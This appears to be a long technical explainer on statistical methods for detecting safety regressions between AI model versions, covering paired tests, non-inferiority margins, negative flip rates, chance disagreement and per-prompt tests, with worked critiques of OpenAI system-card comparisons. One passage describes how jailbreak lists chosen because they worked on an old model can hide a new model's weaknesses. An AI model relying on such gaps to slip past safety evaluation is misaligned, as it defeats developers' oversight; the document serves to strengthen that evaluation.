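A count of flips can only be a whole number, but the bell curve is continuous. The probability of exactly 40 heads is 0.011. The exact test includes all of it, while the bell curve in effect includes only half. The same happens with 60 heads at the other end, so the two missing halves add up to 0.011, which is nearly all of the gap.

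The exact test is also slightly stricter than its threshold suggests, because flips come in whole numbers. With 100 flips, a split of 61 to 39 gives a p-value of 0.035 and a split of 60 to 40 gives 0.057, and no split gives a value in between. If the update had no effect, a developer using the 0.05 threshold would see a false alarm only 3.5% of the time. Either method is defensible if the developer chooses it before seeing the results. In this example, the estimated gain is about 2 points under both methods, but the true gain could plausibly be close to zero.

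The exact test needs one grade from each model on each prompt, and it assumes the prompts are unrelated. For averaged answers or grouped prompts, the paired or clustered standard error works better.

McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction and doesn't measure how many prompts flipped in total. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 prompts had gone from pass to fail and another 200 from fail to pass. The p-value would be 1, and a report could truthfully say "no significant change", even though 40% of the prompts had changed grade. Some flips would occur even between two runs of the same model. The average can also improve significantly when most prompts get worse. In the pattern where 800 prompts worsen slightly and 100 improve greatly, a test with ten answers per prompt would usually find a clearly significant improvement in the average.

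The test can also miss a real change because there are too few prompts. Miller gives a formula for planning the size of a test. With one answer per prompt, the usual threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a true change, it becomes:

prompts needed = 7.85 × variance of the differences ÷ (change to detect)²

To detect a 2-point gain with the variance in the running example, a developer needs 7.85 × 0.0996 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,950 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of a significant result is about 50%.

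### Showing that the new model is no worse

A small test can fail to detect a large decline, yet people often read "no significant change" as "no change". Before a release, the developer usually needs positive evidence that safety has not fallen by more than a tolerable amount.

Medical researchers use a standard method, the non-inferiority test, when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take and only needs to work about as well as the old one. They choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the drugs lies above that loss. For an AI model with a 1-point margin, the lower end of the interval for the average change must be above −1 point.

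Three invented results show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Flips | Average change | 95% interval | Significant change? | Within a 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 negative and 5 positive in 100 prompts | −3 points | −10.0 to 4.0 | No | Not shown |
| 40 negative and 60 positive in 1,000 prompts | +2 points | 0.04 to 3.96 | Borderline | Yes |
| 1,200 negative and 1,000 positive in 100,000 prompts | −0.2 points | −0.29 to −0.11 | Yes | Yes |

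The lack of a significant change in the 100-prompt test is not reassuring, because the data are compatible with a 10-point decline. In the 100,000-prompt test, the new model is almost certainly worse on average, but by an amount the developer had already decided to accept.

Small margins require many prompts. If the two models are equally safe and 10% of prompts flip, a developer needs about 1,960 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. A 1-point margin requires about 7,850, because halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts. A developer may therefore be tempted to choose a generous margin after seeing the results. The developer should set the margin beforehand according to the harm involved, with a much smaller margin for help with weapons than for mild rudeness.

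A margin also needs a stable baseline. If each new model may score 1 point worse than the last, the score can fall 5 points over five releases without any release failing the test. Also comparing each new model with a fixed older model would reveal the accumulated loss.

### Testing many categories

Developers usually split a safety evaluation into categories such as hate, self-harm and extremism, and test each one separately. If they test eight independent categories, each at a significance threshold of 0.05, and none has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 34%.

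The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 8, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories.

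All of these corrections make real declines harder to detect. If every flip in a category is negative, six flips are enough to reach 0.05, but nine are needed to reach 0.00625. For a safety team, missing a real decline is often worse than investigating a false one. The team can reasonably use an uncorrected threshold to decide which categories need more testing, and a corrected one before announcing that a category has changed.

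OpenAI used a lenient threshold of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final response, and compared the estimated rates of policy violations with those from a similar simulation of GPT-5.5. OpenAI flagged differences with a p-value below 0.1 and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would be flagged by chance. The two flagged categories were sexual content, where violations rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and mental health, where they fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of responses as unpaired.

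Testing each category separately can also miss a small decline that occurs in every category. A single test on all the prompts is more likely to detect it, provided the analyst accounts for related prompts.

### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) includes an unusually explicit test of the change between successive models. It compares GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model in the series, on difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled poorly. An asterisk marks each change that is significant by an exact paired McNemar test.

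| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | |

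OpenAI describes the new model as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and sexual content. But the score for hate fell by more than the score for sexual content, which has an asterisk marking the change as statistically significant. Significance depends on the number of conversations and on how many changed result in each direction, and OpenAI publishes neither.

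Readers can estimate the missing numbers for extremism because GPT-5.3 Instant passed every conversation. The estimate assumes that both models answered the same conversations, that OpenAI scored each conversation once per model, and that an asterisk means a p-value below 0.05. Every flip must then be from pass to fail. The two-sided p-value for n flips in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five flips and 0.031 for six. The extremism result has no asterisk, which implies at most five flips. Those flips make up 5.7% of the set, so it can contain at most about 88 conversations.

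GPT-5.2 Instant's older extremism score of 0.981, in the same table, narrows the possible set sizes further. If that model answered the same set, 53 is the only size up to 88 at which whole numbers of passes produce both 0.981 and GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.943. The extremism scores in OpenAI's July card also fit 53 conversations: 0.925 for GPT-5.5, 0.962 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.981 for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. If the set does have 53 conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant failed three that its predecessor passed, which gives a p-value of 0.25.

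If the estimate is right, the test could hardly have detected a serious decline. A model could fall from 53 passes to 48, a drop of 9.4 points, without the change being marked as statistically significant. Three failures in 53 are compatible with a long-run failure rate between about 1% and 16% on conversations of this kind. "Comparable" is too strong a word for that result, which would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

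The table also shows why a developer should compare a model with more than its immediate predecessor. Scores for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.908, 0.845 and then 0.810 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested only the last step, a fall of 3.5 points. The failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19% over all three steps. These rates come from deliberately difficult conversations and do not measure how often ordinary users see such failures.

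Scores fell in six of the eight categories and in all four categories of a separate test with images. The declines in the image test were small, each between 0.8 and 1.8 points, and OpenAI says they had "low statistical significance". A pooled test could show whether they amount to a general decline.

Pairing is harder in another of the card's evaluations, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so the two models soon face different messages. A paired analysis would have to match the starting scenarios and treat each conversation as a group, because messages within a conversation are related. In the category for emotional reliance on the model, the share of acceptable messages fell from 0.995 to 0.963. OpenAI says this drop was not significant and that it saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments.

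OpenAI's other cards are less specific about how it tested results on this kind of benchmark. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports statistically significant improvements in two categories without naming a test. In April, OpenAI said of GPT-5.5 that for "most categories, regressions are not statistically significant", but it didn't identify the exceptions.

The July table for GPT-5.6 has no asterisks. OpenAI says the models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore, where the score fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it names no test for the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that Astra performed as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across its safety evaluations. It calls a decline on hateful image prompts "not statistically significant", again without naming the test. The card does give 95% confidence intervals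 for a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Those intervals show the uncertainty in each model's score, but a reader would still need the paired results to calculate the uncertainty in the difference.

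## Counting prompts that flip from pass to fail

McNemar's test and the confidence interval both concern the average change. The same pairs of grades also show how many prompts went from pass to fail, which a developer may care about even when the average has risen. Such flips are common in published comparisons, but some happen by chance. Running each model a second time is enough to estimate how much of the disagreement between the two models' grades is due to chance, and sometimes to show that some prompts became less likely to pass.

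### Two denominators

The negative flip rate can be calculated as a share of all prompts (4.0% in the running example) or of the prompts the old model passed (4.4%). Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) extended the rate to language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* and, like Yan and colleagues, divided by all items.

The two rates are close when the old model passes almost everything, as on many safety tests. They can point in opposite directions when it doesn't. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned successive versions of several small language models for the same tasks and compared their answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their results give these rates:

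| Update | Accuracy, old to new | Negative flips, share of all problems | Negative flips, share of the old model's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |

The update from Phi 1 has the lowest flip rate across all problems but the highest across the problems the older model solved. Phi 1 solved so few problems that few could flip from pass to fail, but its successor failed most of the ones Phi 1 had solved.

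Dividing by all prompts gives a rate that readers can subtract from the matching rate of positive flips to get the average change. Dividing by the old model's passes is better for someone who relies on the old model and wants to know how often the new one will fail where the old one worked. Readers can calculate both rates if a report gives the four counts.

Yan and colleagues also compare tests of different difficulty using a relative rate, which divides the share of prompts that are negative flips by the share expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the running example, the expected share is 90% × 8% = 7.2%, so the relative rate is 4% ÷ 7.2%, or 56%.

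### How common flips are in published comparisons

Yan and colleagues found flips even between two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. If each classifier was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of all images without changing accuracy.

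Xie and colleagues found the same with BERT, an early language model, which they trained further on classification tasks. Changing only the random seed for this training produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of the examples in four tasks, while accuracy moved by less than one point. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of the examples, about eight times the gain.

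Echterhoff and colleagues report more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, Llama 2 was only 0.2 points more accurate than Llama 1 and had 10.3% negative flips. Phi 1.5 was 37 points more accurate than Phi 1 and had 2.5%. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If we call the share of prompts on which the two models get different grades their disagreement, then

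share of negative flips = (disagreement − average change) ÷ 2

For the running example, this is (10% − 2%) ÷ 2 = 4%. The formula implies that the two Phi models disagreed on about 42% of the HellaSwag questions and the two Llama models on about 21%. The Phi update changed twice as many grades, but almost all of the changes were improvements.

The highest rates in that study, above 60%, come from a summarization test that scores each summary by how many words it shares with a reference summary. Any drop in that score counts as a negative flip, however small, so these rates are not comparable to rates of flipping from pass to fail.

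In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Jia Sheng and Yiwei Lu provide more recent figures. They tested five updates within model families, plus the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. All the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and those in the five main updates have 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, those five updates gave these results:

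| Update | Accuracy change in points | Negative flips | Share of all questions | Share of the old model's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 234 | 7.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 365 | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 274 | 9.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 | 7.2% | 24.7% |

The average change ranged from a slight loss to a 14-point gain, but in every update the new model missed about a quarter or more of the questions the old model had answered correctly. The models had to answer without working through the question, and each got most of the exam wrong, so some of the old models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

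The rates vary much more on the other benchmarks. On GSM8K, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong was lowest for the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 (2.6%) and highest for the Mistral update (23.6%). On a harder mathematics test, the newer Mistral model failed 55% of the problems that the older one had solved, although its overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

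The same problem occurs in search systems. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) tested three neural retrievers as replacements for BM25, a long-established method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. When only the top result counted, the neural retrievers found a relevant passage for more queries overall but failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the queries where BM25 had succeeded, depending on the retriever and the collection.

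They also measured how many successes disappeared after a trivial change. With ten results per query on a set of 3,452 questions, adjusting one of BM25's two settings lost 20 or 23 of its 1,600 successes, while the neural retrievers lost 63 to 97. Most of the neural retrievers' losses therefore came from the change of method.

The definition of success also affected the rate. On questions that need several passages, the replacements failed on about 2% of the questions BM25 had passed when success meant finding one relevant passage, and on 12% to 17% when it meant finding all of them. A safety team that starts counting partial help as a failure could see a similar jump in its flip rate without any change in the models.

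All of these are capability tests, which measure whether a system gives the right answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request. Their flip rates therefore cannot substitute for those of a safety evaluation. When both models pass more than 95% of safety prompts, fewer than 5% can be negative flips, but each one may matter more than a wrong answer in an exam.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) come closer to safety testing in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They study attacks that slightly alter a picture to make an image classifier mislabel it. They rerun the attack against each model and call a picture a "robustness negative flip" if the attack fails to fool the old model but fools the new one. Such flips occurred even when the new classifier was more robust overall.

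The counterpart for a language model would be a harmful request for which a search finds no working jailbreak (a wording that gets around a refusal) against the old model but finds one against the new model. Many developers instead keep a fixed list of known jailbreaks. If they chose each item because it worked on the old model, the list can show almost no negative flips, since a prompt has to pass under the old model before it can flip to a fail. On such a list, the new model can look like a pure improvement even if it has new weaknesses.

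### Sending risky prompts back to the old model

If developers could predict which prompts will flip, they could keep the old model running and send those prompts to it. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending 10% of the prompts back each time. They compared two ways of choosing the prompts, one based on the new model's confidence in its own answer and the other on signals of how differently the two models rate the same text. The table shows results for the second. Its counts of lost gains are inferred from the published changes in accuracy.

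| Update and benchmark | Negative flips repaired | Gains lost | Accuracy change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, mathematics | 12 of 45 | about 16 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 8 of 26 | about 8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 5 of 17 | about 2 | +1.8 |

A random choice would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so the signals were informative. But the models also differ on prompts that the new model has fixed, and sending these back to the old model undoes the improvement. Only the Gemma case showed a clear net gain, of three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Confidence worked better in the Qwen case, where it caught 18 of the 45 flips, but it caught none in the Gemma case.

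In the running example, sending a random tenth of the prompts back would repair about four negative flips and lose about six positive ones. A better option for harmful requests might be to refuse whenever either model refuses. Irankhah and Arif's equivalent is to return both systems' results, which necessarily removes negative flips but can double the length of the output. With the refusal rule, the developer's system would fail only the 40 prompts that both models fail, but it would cost twice as much to run and would refuse every harmless request that either model wrongly refuses.

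### Flips that happen by chance

The classifiers in the older studies give the same answer every time, so each flip is a lasting difference between two models. When a language model samples its answers, some flips happen by chance. If the old model passes a prompt with probability p and the new model passes it with probability q, the probability of a negative flip is p × (1 − q). For a prompt that both models pass 90% of the time, this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A test of 1,000 such prompts would produce about 90 negative flips and 90 positive flips even if the update had changed nothing.

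Sheng and Lu avoid most of this variation by having the models always take the most probable token. The flips they count are real differences at that setting, but the differences may be small at the setting people use. If the old model slightly favors the token that leads to the right answer and the new one slightly favors another, the grade flips from pass to fail, even though the pass probability under normal sampling may have dropped only from 51% to 49%. Cacioli argues for repeated sampling instead of single-answer flip rates for this kind of comparison.

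Chance flips can be measured by running the same model twice. Self-disagreement is the share of prompts on which the two runs get different grades. For a prompt with pass probability p, the chance of different grades is 2 × p × (1 − p), which is 18% when p is 90% and peaks at 50% when p is 50%. On average, half of these disagreements go from pass to fail, so a model with 6% self-disagreement would show about 3% negative flips when compared with itself.

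Larsen's results suggest how large self-disagreement can be on harmful requests. In five runs of Llama 3.1 8B at the same temperature, the label changed at least once on 5.1% of prompts at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. Five runs have more chances to differ than two. Larsen also published the average share of runs that received each prompt's most common label. Together, these figures imply that a random pair of runs differed on about 2.5% to 2.8% of prompts at temperature zero and 12% to 14% at temperature 1. Self-disagreement in pass-or-fail grades would be the same or lower, because some changes were between two labels that a developer might both count as failures.

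Some of this variation comes from inconsistent grading, which also affects the comparison between models. The measurement should include it, so the developer should grade every response afresh, even when two runs produce identical text.

### Subtracting the chance disagreement

The correction needs only elementary algebra and does not come from a published study. For one prompt, assuming that the runs are independent, the chance that the two models get different grades is

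p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The mean of the two models' self-disagreements on that prompt is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (q − p)². Averaged over all the prompts, this gives

average of (q − p)² = disagreement between the models − mean self-disagreement

The left side is the average squared change in pass probability. Squaring prevents gains and losses from canceling, so the average is zero only if no prompt's pass probability changed.

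Suppose the developer in the running example runs both models a second time. The old model disagrees with itself on 6% of the prompts and the new one on 5%, while the two models disagree with each other on 10%. Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between models gives an average squared change of 0.10 − 0.055 = 0.045, and its square root is 0.21. The typical change per prompt is therefore about 21 points, even though the average changed by only 2 points.

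"Typical" needs care, because squaring gives more weight to large changes. An average squared change of 0.045 could come from 45 prompts in 1,000 that reversed completely or from 180 that moved by 50 points each. Both are much less uniform than a 2-point improvement on every prompt, which would give an average squared change of 0.0004.

The same calculation separates the three patterns that give identical results when each model answers once:

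| Pattern | Old model's self-disagreement | New model's self-disagreement | Average squared change | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 weak prompts improve slightly | 10.0% | 9.6% | 0.002 | 4 points |
| 20 prompts improve greatly | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.020 | 14 points |
| 800 prompts worsen slightly and 100 improve greatly | 0% | 12.4% | 0.038 | 19 points |

In the last pattern, the old model's results never varied and the new model's often do, and this rise in self-disagreement is itself a warning sign.

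With two runs of each model, the calculation comes down to counting. The table below gives one set of results that fits the running example:

| | New model passes twice | New model passes once | New model fails twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes twice | 827 | 25 | 18 | 870 |
| Old model passes once | 36 | 10 | 14 | 60 |
| Old model fails twice | 32 | 15 | 23 | 70 |
| Total | 895 | 50 | 55 | 1,000 |

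Averaged over the four ways to pair an old run with a new run, the table gives the same 860, 40, 60 and 40 as before. To estimate the average squared change, the developer adds the prompts that reversed completely (18 + 32), subtracts half of those with mixed results under both models (10 ÷ 2), and divides by 1,000, which again gives 0.045. The subtraction is needed because prompts whose results vary under both models will sometimes appear to reverse completely by luck.

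The estimate depends on the second run generating new answers. If the software returns saved answers from the first run, or if both runs use the same random seed, self-disagreement will look too low and the change between models too large. The estimate can also fall slightly below zero by chance, which means that the two models disagree with each other no more than each does with itself.

### The smallest possible share of worsened prompts

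If the average squared change is large but the average change is small, some prompts must have worsened. A pass probability can change by at most 1, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average absolute change is at least as large as the average squared change. In the example, the average absolute change is at least 0.045.

The average size of the changes is the average gain plus the average loss, and the average change is the gain minus the loss. If the sum is at least 0.045 and the difference is 0.02, then twice the loss is at least 0.025. The average loss is therefore at least 0.0125, or 1.25 points. No prompt can lose more than 100 points, so at least 1.25% of the prompts must have worsened:

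worsened share ≥ (average squared change − average change) ÷ 2

In a set of 1,000 that means at least 13 prompts, before allowing for sampling error.

Subtracting half the mean self-disagreement from the negative flip rate gives the same result as the formula more quickly, here 4% − 2.75% = 1.25%. Half the mean self-disagreement is the rate of negative flips that a developer would see, on average, from comparing each model with itself, so subtracting it is a correction for noise. The remainder is only a minimum for the share of prompts that got worse, not an estimate of that share.

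The true share can be far higher than the minimum. In the pattern where 800 prompts worsen slightly and 100 improve greatly, the minimum is 0.9% and the true share is 80%. The formula is exact only if every prompt that changed went from always passing to always failing, or the reverse. In the pattern where 200 weak prompts improve slightly, the formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative because a share cannot be below zero.

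If a developer can rule out very large changes, the minimum share of prompts that must have worsened is higher. In the example, if no prompt moved by more than 50 points, at least 7% must have worsened, because it takes more small changes to produce the same average squared change. Such a limit is often hard to justify in safety work, where one round of training may close a particular jailbreak completely.

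### Allowing for sampling error

These figures are subject to sampling error because they come from a limited number of prompts and runs. The bootstrap, a standard method for estimating that error, works well here. The developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. All four grades for a prompt stay together. The developer then recalculates the average squared change, the average change and the minimum share of worsened prompts for the new set, and repeats the process several thousand times.

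The middle 95% of the results forms an approximate confidence interval. For the table of double runs, the interval for the average squared change is about 0.031 to 0.059, which corresponds to a typical change of 18 to 24 points. The interval for the minimum share of worsened prompts is about 0.3% to 2.2%. Its lower end is above zero, so the evidence that at least some prompts worsened is fairly strong, although 0.3% is only three prompts in 1,000.

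The developer should draw whole prompts rather than individual answers, because drawing answers would break the pairing and treat four grades for one prompt as if they came from different prompts. If the set contains several versions of the same request, the developer should draw them together as a group. More runs per prompt also help, because the developer can average the disagreements over all available pairs of runs.

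If the interval for the minimum includes zero, the developer has not shown that the new model is at least as good on every prompt. Small losses spread over many prompts barely raise the average squared change. If the new model did 4 points worse on 500 prompts and 8 points better on the other 500, the average would rise by 2 points and the average squared change would be only 0.004. The formula would give a negative minimum however many prompts were tested, even though the model had worsened on half of them.

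## Identifying which prompts got worse

Two runs of each model showed that at least 13 of the 1,000 prompts in the running example got worse, but not which ones. A developer needs a list of these prompts to fix the problem or judge how serious it is. Making the list requires more answers to each prompt and a test strict enough to exclude most prompts that appear worse only by chance.

### What ten answers can show

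Larsen measured how many answers it takes to label a prompt correctly. He treated the most common label among a prompt's 20 answers as the correct one and checked how often a smaller random sample of those answers gave the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched 92.5% of the time, three answers 95.1% and ten answers 97.8%. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of small samples, because the samples come from the same 20 answers that define the correct label.

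Matching the most common label is also a lenient standard. If a prompt's pass probability falls from 95% to 60%, its most common label is still "pass", even though it now fails eight times as often.

Estimating the pass probability itself is harder. If both models pass a prompt half the time and each answers it ten times, the difference between their observed pass rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A gap of 40 points in either direction would not be surprising, even though the pass probability has not changed.

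### Fisher's exact test and false discoveries

Fisher's exact test compares the two models' answers to a single prompt. Suppose each model answers ten times, and the old model never fails while the new one fails four times. If the models were equally likely to fail, the four failures would be distributed at random among the 20 answers, and all four would come from the new model 4.3% of the time. This 4.3% is the one-sided p-value, which counts only evidence that the new model is worse. The test treats the answers as unpaired, which is correct within one prompt because nothing links the old model's third answer to the new model's third answer.

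| Old model's passes | New model's passes | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.105 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.043 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.016 |
| 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.0015 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.000005 |

With ten answers from each model, the test misses many real declines. A drop from 90% to 60% on a prompt produces a p-value below 0.05 only about 29% of the time. Detecting that drop 80% of the time takes about 30 answers from each model.

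If a developer tests 1,000 prompts on which the model's behavior has not changed, a threshold of 0.05 can produce up to 50 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.00005, but a prompt that the old model passed all ten times would then be flagged only if the new model failed it all ten times.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more practical. The developer chooses a tolerable share of false alarms among the flagged prompts, say 10%, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has a limit of 1/1,000 × 0.10, the second smallest 2/1,000 × 0.10, and so on. The developer finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that prompt and every prompt with a smaller p-value.

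The method flags 20 prompts only if the twentieth-smallest p-value is 0.002 or less. If the old model passed a prompt ten times, the new model must have passed it at most three times to reach that threshold. With only five answers from each model, the smallest possible p-value is 0.004, so the method flags nothing unless at least 40 prompts go from five passes to none.

### Zhong's mixed groups

A developer can often show that results worsened on many prompts before being able to identify which ones. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to do this for BERT, developed to find out whether larger versions were better on every test item or only on average.

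Directly comparing one model of each size was misleading because the random seed also affected which items a model got right. BERT-Base, the second-largest version, beat BERT-Large on 4.5% of the items in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but two copies of BERT-Base that differed only in the random seed for their final training disagreed on about 8%. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained 50 models of each size, with ten seeds for the initial training and five for the final training, and defined an item's accuracy as the share of models that got it right.

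Their method then has four steps:

1. For each item, subtract the smaller models' accuracy from the larger models' accuracy.
2. Count the items on which accuracy fell by at least some chosen amount, such as 40 points.
3. Make two mixed groups, each containing half of the smaller models and half of the larger ones, and count the items on which the second group does worse than the first by at least the same amount. Because the groups have the same makeup, only chance can separate them.
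4. Subtract the count for the mixed groups from the real count. On average, the result is no larger than the true share of worsened items.

The last step works because of the items on which the larger models are at least as accurate as the smaller ones. On these items, a big fall is no more likely in the real comparison, where all the larger models are on one side, than in the mixed comparison. They therefore add at least as much to the mixed count as to the real one, so any surplus in the real count must come from items that did worsen.

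The proof requires independent runs, and models that share an initial training run are not independent. Treating all 50 as independent gave a lower bound of 6% for the smallest version, BERT-Mini, against BERT-Large. Combining the five models from each initial run into one gave ten independent sets of answers per size, and these results:

| Fall in accuracy | Items, real comparison | Items, mixed groups | Difference |
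|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points or more | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| 90 points or more | 0.91% | almost 0% | 0.91% |
| 100 points | 0.48% | almost 0% | 0.48% |

The largest difference gives the best lower bound. BERT-Large was therefore worse than BERT-Mini on at least about 4% of these items, even though its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. Across three tasks, it was worse on at least 1% to 4% of items, while its overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher.

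Choosing the best threshold after seeing the data inflates the bound somewhat. Zhong and colleagues put the inflation at no more than about 10% of the estimate, although in their results it reached 15% for one pair, BERT-Base and BERT-Large.

Fisher's test with the Benjamini-Hochberg method gave much weaker results on the same data. With ten independent runs per size, it put the worsened share at 1.9% or more for BERT-Mini against BERT-Large and detected no worsening for BERT-Base against BERT-Large, where the mixed groups gave a lower bound of 1.2%. With two runs per size, the smallest possible p-value from Fisher's test is 17%, so it can't flag any individual item, but the mixed groups still gave a lower bound of 1.9% for BERT-Mini against BERT-Large.

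A developer can use the method on two language models by splitting each model's ten answers to a prompt into halves. In the pattern where 800 prompts fall from 100% to 95% and 100 prompts rise from 0% to 60%, the method gives an expected bound of about 14% when it counts every prompt on which the new model passes fewer times than the old one. That is far below the true 80%, but well above the 0.9% from the squared-change correction.

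The threshold also affects how reliably we can identify which prompts got worse. In the BERT comparison, a threshold of 40 points gave the best count of declines, but about one in twelve of the flagged items could have been flagged by chance. At 90 points, nearly every flagged item is a real decline.

### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli tackled the same problem with the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology that Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. Therapists can use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. The index is the change divided by its standard error, and the change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

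*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) uses the index in the ordinary way, to classify each participant as improved, unchanged or worse at showing empathy. It estimates measurement error from an untreated control group. A developer can use a second set of answers from the old model as the equivalent of that control group.

Cacioli's 2,000 exam questions came in equal numbers from physics, law, psychology and economics, and each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. To measure how consistent the scores were, he repeatedly split the ten answers into two halves and correlated them. For the Llama models this gave errors of 5.8 and 6.2 points, which combine to

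√(5.8² + 6.2²) = 8.5 points

and 1.96 × 8.5 is 16.7 points. Scores move in steps of 10 points, so a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable.

Items that both models always got right or always got wrong can't show a change. Removing them left 952 items for the Llama pair and 652 for the Qwen pair.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
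| Improved, share of all items | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Worsened, share of all items | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Improved, share of remaining items | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Worsened, share of remaining items | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The changes were often large. Half of the Qwen items counted as changed had shifted by at least nine answers in ten, which sampling noise would almost never produce.

The Llama counts of changed items are inconsistent. The shares of all 2,000 items imply 426 changed items, but the shares of the 952 remaining items imply 591, which is impossible because the 952 are a subset of the 2,000. By the stated threshold, every item that moved by at least two answers in ten should count as changed, and another figure in the paper puts that number at about 537. For Qwen, both sets of shares imply 560 changed items.

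### A permutation check that Qwen's worsenings failed

Cacioli tested whether chance could explain the counts by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and recounting. For Qwen, 95% of the shuffles produced 299 or fewer worsened items. The real count was 254, so he concludes that chance could have produced it. The 306 improvements narrowly exceeded the 95% limit. For Llama, he reports that the 321 improvements and 270 worsenings both exceeded the limit of 229.

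This check probably could not answer the question. He describes the shuffling as "block-level", which suggests that it swapped all ten of one model's answers to an item with all ten of the other's. Such a swap reverses the direction of a change but keeps its size. Every shuffle would then contain the same 560 changed items, with about 280 improving and about 280 worsening. In 95% of shuffles, no more than about 299 items would worsen, which matches the published limit.

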